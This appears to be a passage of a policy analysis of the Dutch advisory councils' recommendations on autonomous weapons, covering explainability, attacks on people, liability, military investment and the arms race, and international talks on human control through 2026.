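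Machine learning makes the reviews harder. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. A weapon that kept learning during a mission could need a new review within hours. In practice, a state would have to freeze the relevant software before deployment and review each update.

### Can the AI be explainable at all times?

In Recommendation 8, the AIV and CAVV ask the government to base its policy on explainable AI. They say the models in a weapon and the data behind them must be explainable "at all times", so that people can see which values and choices the design contains and correct them. The government embraced this recommendation, and Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that the defence organisation was drawing up design guidelines and that auditors should be able to test its algorithms against standards.

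If a gun follows fixed rules, an engineer can meet this demand by pointing to the speed and course that made it fire. The demand is much harder to meet for a munition that recognises vehicles with a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules people wrote. Its makers can measure how often it errs on test images and show which parts of an image most influenced a result, but they still can't be certain how it will classify a damaged lorry of a kind that was not in its training examples.

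*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis on the Dutch army, found the same difficulty in practice. Schipper studied three policy documents and interviewed eleven people with operational, legal or technical expertise. The interviews suggested that a thorough Article 36 review before use was feasible only to a limited extent.

Schipper also examined the Glassbox Framework, a method that checks a system's observable behaviour instead of explaining its inner workings. Testers could use it to verify, for example, that a weapon stays within its assigned area. But Schipper found it of limited use for assessing distinction, proportionality and necessity, which are the hardest judgements in an attack.

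The ICRC says users must be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. They need to know its sensors, target profile and likely errors, and how an enemy might deceive it, but they don't need a full account of the mathematics. Soldiers already need such knowledge for guided bombs, because an enemy can interfere with satellite guidance or block a laser with smoke. Some weapons would still fail this test. People can predict a complex swarm's behaviour only as probabilities, and the ICRC concludes that a swarm based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

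People can explain how a weapon that relies on machine learning performed under test conditions, but they cannot explain every decision it makes at all times. Recommendation 8 would be more workable if it restricted each weapon to conditions like those of its tests. That restriction would also depend on reliable testing methods, and in 2026 the Dutch government told parliament that it was still studying how to verify and validate military AI.

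### Force against people

The AIV and CAVV disagree with the ICRC about whether autonomous weapons may attack people. In May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people directly, including soldiers. The AIV and CAVV would allow semi-autonomous weapons to target people under meaningful human control if those people are combatants or others who take a direct part in the fighting. They argue that in some situations the risk to civilians would be minimal.

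Part of this disagreement comes from definitions. The ICRC noted that some sentry guns already selected human targets by themselves, but did not count them as autonomous because a person still had to authorise the shot. It therefore has no special objection to weapons at the first three levels of the advisers' scale, where a person chooses or approves every target. The dispute is over level 4, where the weapon selects and attacks people while someone supervises.

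The ICRC's legal argument is that a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and soldiers can surrender in many ways. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC notes that a sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one preparing to shoulder it. The advisers' answer does not address this, because wounded and surrendering soldiers can also be present where there are no civilians. A supervisor might notice them in time, but is unlikely to when many weapons attack at once.

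The ethical argument is that a machine reduces a human life to sensor data, and nobody makes a morally responsible decision to kill that person. Using a machine also removes the chance that a soldier will show mercy when the law permits killing. One difficulty with this argument is that the ICRC would still let autonomous weapons attack tanks with crews inside. The ICRC acknowledges that its concerns extend to any weapon that endangers people, but considers them most acute when people are the direct target. The 1997 mine treaty is a precedent for this distinction, since it bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

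The Dutch position has remained closer to the advisers' view. The categories the Netherlands suggested prohibiting in 2024 include weapons designed to attack civilians and weapons whose effects people cannot reasonably predict and control, but not all weapons that target people.

### Who answers for unlawful harm?

Suppose the munition over the town hits a civilian bus. The advisers discuss four parties who might have to answer for it.

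| Party | Possible ground for liability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Meant to attack civilians, or knowingly accepted the risk | Often had little control and no such intent |
| Commander | Failed to prevent or punish known crimes by subordinates, or recklessly activated an unpredictable weapon | Could not have foreseen every malfunction |
| Developer | Programmed the weapon to break the law, or was negligent under civil law | Worked far from the battlefield, and failures often have several causes |
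| State | Violated international law, or neglected its duty of care | May have done neither if the strike was a true accident |

International criminal law usually requires that the accused intended the consequences or was aware of them, but the operator in this example wanted to hit a military vehicle. Prosecutors might still rely on *dolus eventualis*, the idea that a person who foresees a harmful result and accepts the risk is guilty. The AIV and CAVV think one could argue that international criminal law already includes this standard.

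A new protocol could also punish negligence, as some national laws do. Dutch law does so in cases such as culpable homicide. But neither standard covers a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen, and the advisers would find it morally indefensible to punish an operator for one.

Spreading human control across a weapon's whole life cycle makes individual guilt even harder to establish. The programmer, buyer, commander and operator may each have done their job properly, and the advisers concede that quite possibly nobody will be liable. They recommend a culture of "shared responsibility" but warn against dividing responsibility among too many people.

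For this reason they suggest strict state liability, especially for technical defects and design flaws. The state would have to pay for the damage even if it had taken all reasonable care and broken no rule, so the families of the bus passengers would not need to prove fault. States can also afford compensation more easily than individuals, and having to pay it would encourage them to demand better weapons. Some treaties, such as those on space activities, already impose this kind of liability, but states would need a new treaty to apply it to autonomous weapons.

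The proposal exempts states from paying for harm from lawful attacks on military targets. A state could therefore claim that the munition had worked properly and that the bus was too close to an enemy vehicle, and the families would have to dispute this with data that the state holds. Strict liability would probably help them only if states also had to keep this data and show it to a court.

Hoekstra and Ollongren acknowledged that existing law does not include strict liability for these weapons. They promised to explore the options for state responsibility and raise them in the international debate, and mentioned a SIPRI study on the subject that the Netherlands was helping to fund. SIPRI published a report on accountability for autonomous weapons in October 2022. But in its 2024 submission, the Netherlands only restated that states are responsible for unlawful acts and did not mention strict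 liability. In the 2025–2026 parliamentary year, the Dutch government referred parliament to further research on human control and liability by ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch research project on military AI.

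## Why did the advisers also call for investment?

The AIV and CAVV recommended that the Netherlands develop, buy and use semi-autonomous weapons with its allies, on condition that states regulate them better. They did not say how much the Netherlands should spend, and the spending figures they gave for other powers are hard to compare.

### The argument for having them

The AIV and CAVV called for investment partly because other countries were building up semi-autonomous forces, which had also led them to call for a ban. Some of the new threats also move too fast for people to stop. The advisers give the example of a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. An automatic air defence system can respond to one in a split second, before a crew could react.

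Semi-autonomous weapons also have general military advantages. Machines can do "dull, dirty and dangerous" work, such as clearing mines or carrying supplies to the front, which protects soldiers and lets a small force do more. The advisers consider autonomous systems generally faster and more precise, and point out that people using force may be tired or hesitate. Finally, a country the size of the Netherlands cannot keep up alone, so it has to share the costs with allies, and its systems have to work with theirs.

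The missile example is convincing, but it mainly justifies defensive systems such as the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, which the Netherlands already had. The advisers also want to fund offensive uses, for which speed is often a weaker reason because the attacker can choose when to strike. They warn that offensive use may make governments more willing to go to war, since they can send machines instead of risking their own soldiers. They do not explain why the advantages outweigh this risk.

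Whether the claim about precision holds depends on where the weapon operates. In their chapter on technology, the advisers say AI works best in controlled environments where it has learned from large amounts of data. Progress is fastest in the air, which is fairly predictable. Land has far more obstacles, and under water data travels too slowly for systems to communicate easily. Existing systems were often not robust enough and used too much energy, and the advisers did not expect a quick solution. In 2021 these limits were a stronger reason to fund research than to make large purchases, but the advisers recommended both without saying which should come first.

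### How much were other powers investing?

The advisers write that the United States, China and Russia invest tens of billions of euros in disruptive technologies for military use. The figures they give for the three countries measure different things.

| Power | Figure in the advice | Problem with comparing it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | €3.3 billion in 2010 and an estimated €14 billion by 2021 | The 2010 figure is for semi-autonomous weapons in one year; the later one covers a whole drone programme and seems to be a running total. |
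| China | About €3.7 billion in drone technology | The advisers do not say over what period. |
| EU member states | At least €6.5 billion in drone technology in 2021 | This is a forecast of purchases and may leave out research. |
| Russia | A third of its combat power semi-autonomous by 2030 | This is an aim, and the advisers do not say how to measure combat power. |

In the endnotes, the main source for the American, Chinese and European sums is Justin Haner and Denise Garcia's 2019 article *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*. Its figures for 2021 must have been forecasts. The advisers give no separate source for Russia's aim.

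The advisers also say that the American programme includes 3,447 new unmanned ground, sea and air systems. Their source, Gettinger's *Summary of Drone Spending in the FY 2019 Defense Budget Request* (2018), gives this as the number of drones the Pentagon asked to buy in a single year. About 3,070 of them were small aircraft, a type the American forces used mostly for reconnaissance. The request totalled $9.39 billion, so €14 billion would have paid for less than two years at that rate.

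A drone budget is a poor measure of investment in autonomous weapons. Only $866 million of the request, about 9%, was for autonomy, swarms and teams of people and machines. The largest single item was the Reaper, which people fly by remote control. The figure of 3,447 also excludes 1,618 Switchblade loitering munitions, which Gettinger counted separately. Of the weapons in the request, these most resemble the ones in the Dutch debate.

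The advisers state that the United States deployed more than 8,000 drones and 12,000 armed ground vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their source is a 2015 article in China's *Liberation Army Daily*, which they cite secondhand from a report for an American congressional commission. The word "armed" is doubtful, because many American ground robots in those wars were used for bomb disposal and carried no weapons.

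The American figures support the argument that Dutch forces must be able to work with the United States, a technologically advanced ally. Even if accurate, they are not evidence of a threat to the Netherlands. The argument about rivals depends on China and Russia, for which the advisers had less evidence.

**China** aims to have a technologically advanced military by 2035, and the advisers say it has been closing the gap with the United States. Its exact plans for AI were less clear. The American think tank Brookings (2020) noted that Chinese leaders had made AI a priority for modernising the military, but that the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had published no official AI strategy.

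In February 2021, the Dutch intelligence services and the national coordinator for counterterrorism warned that China was gathering knowledge in the Netherlands by legal and illegal means, including espionage. The advisers see a significant threat to the chip industry because the Netherlands is home to the chipmaker NXP and to ASML, which makes machines for producing chips. Military AI depends on advanced chips, so protecting these companies could slow a rival even if the Netherlands acquired no new weapons.

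**Russia** has had to develop more of its own systems since Western sanctions began in 2014. The advisers say it invests less than the United States, China or the EU, and many of the Russian weapons they list, such as ballistic and anti-satellite missiles, are not specifically autonomous. Its Uran-9, an unmanned tank, performed badly in Syria when it moved far from its operators and into difficult terrain. This shows that a country can be far from having the working weapons it aims to build, though one failure does not prove that the programme will fail.

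Smaller countries' use of drones is better evidence that the technology already mattered in war. According to the advisers, Turkish drones gave the Libyan government of the time a decisive advantage in 2019 and did the same for Azerbaijan in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. These drones were cheap, and Turkey exported them to several countries. Israel used a swarm of AI-controlled drones in Gaza in 2021. Islamic State had already attacked with drones in 2017, when states struggled to detect them in time. These cases support investment in defence against drones in particular, because even a group without an aircraft industry can obtain drones.

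### What the advisers wanted to fund

The AIV and CAVV asked for more money and staff for AI, robotics, quantum computing and the responsible use of data. They set no budget, timetable or order of priority, so parliament could not use the advice to judge whether a particular defence budget was large enough.

Quantum computing has the weakest connection to these weapons. The advisers expect it to hugely increase the computing power of semi-autonomous systems, but quantum computers are faster only for certain kinds of problem, and recognising a vehicle in a video image is not obviously one of them. The advisers also worry that quantum computers could break the encryption that protects military communications. This concern is better founded, but it calls for new encryption rather than quantum computing in the weapons themselves.

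In Recommendation 6, the advisers ask the Netherlands to develop and produce semi-autonomous weapons jointly with EU partners, the United States, the United Kingdom and other NATO allies. The same countries should coordinate export controls and screen foreign investments in dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses. This would make it harder for China and Russia to use European technology to fill gaps in their own forces. The advisers also want the EU and NATO to set up platforms where governments, companies and researchers can discuss the industrial, legal and ethical questions.

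The advisers see division as the EU's main problem. Its members had a combined defence budget of €234 billion, the second largest in the world, but mostly developed these weapons separately. France and Sweden supported semi-autonomous lethal weapons, while Austria opposed them. France wanted the EU to develop more of the technology itself, and Germany wanted it to lead on regulation. If the drone figures for the EU and China both cover one year, the EU was already spending far more than China. That would support pooling existing budgets more than increasing them, though the advisers call for both.

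In Recommendation 7, the advisers ask the Netherlands to take a leading role in getting NATO allies to agree on common standards. Without such standards, a Dutch ship might not be able to use the targeting data of an American drone. Common standards could also spread safeguards, for example by requiring every ally's weapons to have the same way of aborting an attack. But NATO cannot legislate, so each member would have to adopt such a requirement itself.

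Recommendation 9 concerns contracts with companies and research institutes. Before buying a weapon, the government should assess what its developers have done to help people control it, reduce automation bias and build in ethical limits. Contracts should require these measures from the development phase onwards. This is one of the most practical proposals in the advice, because a buyer can refuse to pay for a weapon without them. But the Netherlands is a small customer, and a large foreign supplier may not redesign a weapon for it. Buying together with allies would give it more influence.

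### Does investment feed the arms race?

The advisers blame rivalry between states for the lack of regulation, yet they recommend investments that could intensify that rivalry. Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* reported that PAX saw "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race". Experts warned in the same article that rushing to develop autonomous weapons, which can be erratic and easy to steal, would make violent conflict more likely.

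The AIV and CAVV share part of this concern. They expect greater instability because dual-use technology is developing rapidly, unarmed systems are easy to arm, and semi-autonomous weapons are spreading and being used more. Dutch purchases would add to that use, and joint production might make the weapons cheaper for others to buy.

The advisers answer that investment must have a clear direction and purpose and remain under government supervision. Supervision can help keep Dutch weapons lawful, but it does little about the arms race. Russian planners cannot inspect the software that limits a Dutch drone, so they have to prepare for what the drone could do in a war. The advisers made a similar point about inspections when they rejected a moratorium in 2015.

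It is also unclear which rules must exist before the Netherlands invests. If the advisers meant a new international agreement, the government would still have been waiting at the end of 2026. If they meant Dutch policy and contracts, the condition is easier to meet but gives other states no reason to hold back. They probably meant Dutch policy and contracts, since they considered the need for these weapons urgent.

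The advisers could have given a better answer by pointing out that Dutch restraint alone would hardly slow China or Russia, and could leave Dutch soldiers without protection against weapons that already exist. But this reasoning is weaker for NATO or the EU, whose joint programmes are large enough for rivals to respond to. The objection is therefore more serious for the cooperation the advisers recommend than for a purely Dutch programme.

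The threat to other countries also depends on what the allies buy. A system that shoots down drones over a port usually threatens other countries less than a swarm designed to attack their air bases. Export controls and investment screening can slow a rival's progress without adding weapons, though the rival may respond by building its own industry. The advisers could have reduced the conflict between regulation and investment by putting these measures first, but they also wanted to fund offensive technology.

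### The government's reply

In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Hoekstra and Ollongren called partially autonomous weapons indispensable for defending the Netherlands and NATO territory. They largely accepted Recommendation 6, endorsed Recommendation 9 and promised to argue even more strongly for the common standards in Recommendation 7. They did not specify a budget for any of the three.

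The ministers planned to work through NATO's research organisation, which involves about 5,000 scientists, and through the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development. The fund does not support lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over selecting and attacking human targets. This restriction limits the kind of investment the advisers wanted, but it is narrower than their proposed ban because a weapon that attacks only radars could still qualify for funding.

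Hoekstra and Ollongren added a warning that the advisers had not stressed. They did not want the Netherlands to depend completely on another power for certain technologies, "even if the power in question is an ally". They were concerned about dependence in knowledge and industry as well as in military operations, and the government may put sovereignty before cooperation. This complicates Recommendation 6, because joint production is cheaper when each country makes only part of a system. The Netherlands faced this problem again in 2026 over the software of the American uncrewed combat aircraft.

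The ministers relied mainly on existing rules to control exports. The EU's list of controlled dual-use goods follows decisions that states make by consensus in international export control regimes. The two most relevant to autonomous weapons are the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Russia belongs to both, so it can block additions to their control lists. The EU and its members can add their own controls, but these are less effective if other suppliers do not adopt similar ones.

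The government was also preparing to screen investments in the defence industry, and had sent parliament a bill on takeovers of vital companies and makers of sensitive technology. The law, which took effect in June 2023, lets the government prohibit a takeover or impose conditions on it. This part of Recommendation 6 therefore has a firmer legal basis than most of the advice.

### The conference in The Hague

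The ministers also announced an international conference to put military AI higher on the global agenda. The Netherlands held the conference, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. It drew 80 government delegations and 2,000 participants from more than 100 countries. Almost 60 states, including the United States and China, joined a "Call to Action" on the responsible use of military AI. The ministers described those two countries as the most important investors.

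In the 2023 written exchange, Hammelburg asked why the government had not used the conference to commit states to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The ministers answered that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach, which they hoped would contribute to stronger regulation over time. They still wanted to pursue the ban in the CCW.

This approach brought China and the United States into the same declaration, but the declaration was not binding and did not secure their continued support. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint, also non-binding, but China did not.

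### Investment since 2022

The war in Ukraine has made the military case for investment much stronger than it was in 2021. Russia and Ukraine have used drones in enormous numbers. People pilot most of them remotely, but some have software that can guide the last part of an attack after jamming has cut the connection. Autonomy is therefore useful even in cheap weapons, and it takes over when the operator can no longer intervene.

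The Netherlands has responded by investing in defence before any international rules on autonomous weapons were in place. In October 2024 its defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, announced €400 million for developing drones with Ukraine. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO leaders set a target of 3.5% of national income for core defence spending by 2035. Neither commitment specifies an amount for autonomous functions, so they do not show how far the government has followed the advice.

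China's progress still depends partly on chips. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, and that China was probably many years behind. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him on the need for American AI companies to keep their lead. Bessent was defending his government's export policy, so his estimate is not neutral, and China can still produce large numbers of simpler drones despite a lag in chips. Russia has until 2030 to make a third of its combat power semi-autonomous, but nobody can tell whether it is on course because the target's terms are undefined.

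### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the week of the CCW review conference. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. If he is right, rivals can still reach some agreements on military AI, as the advisers hoped when they called for both investment and regulation.

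But the agreement is vague. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which covers much less. Firing a single shot from a sentry gun is a military decision but hardly a major action. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) adds that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

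Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI at the time of the meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. That same week in Geneva, the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. Bessent's narrower wording would require little change from either country, because it rules out only major operations that start without human involvement. A commander could launch a swarm, have no further control over it, and still comply, although the advisers would consider the swarm fully autonomous and want it banned.
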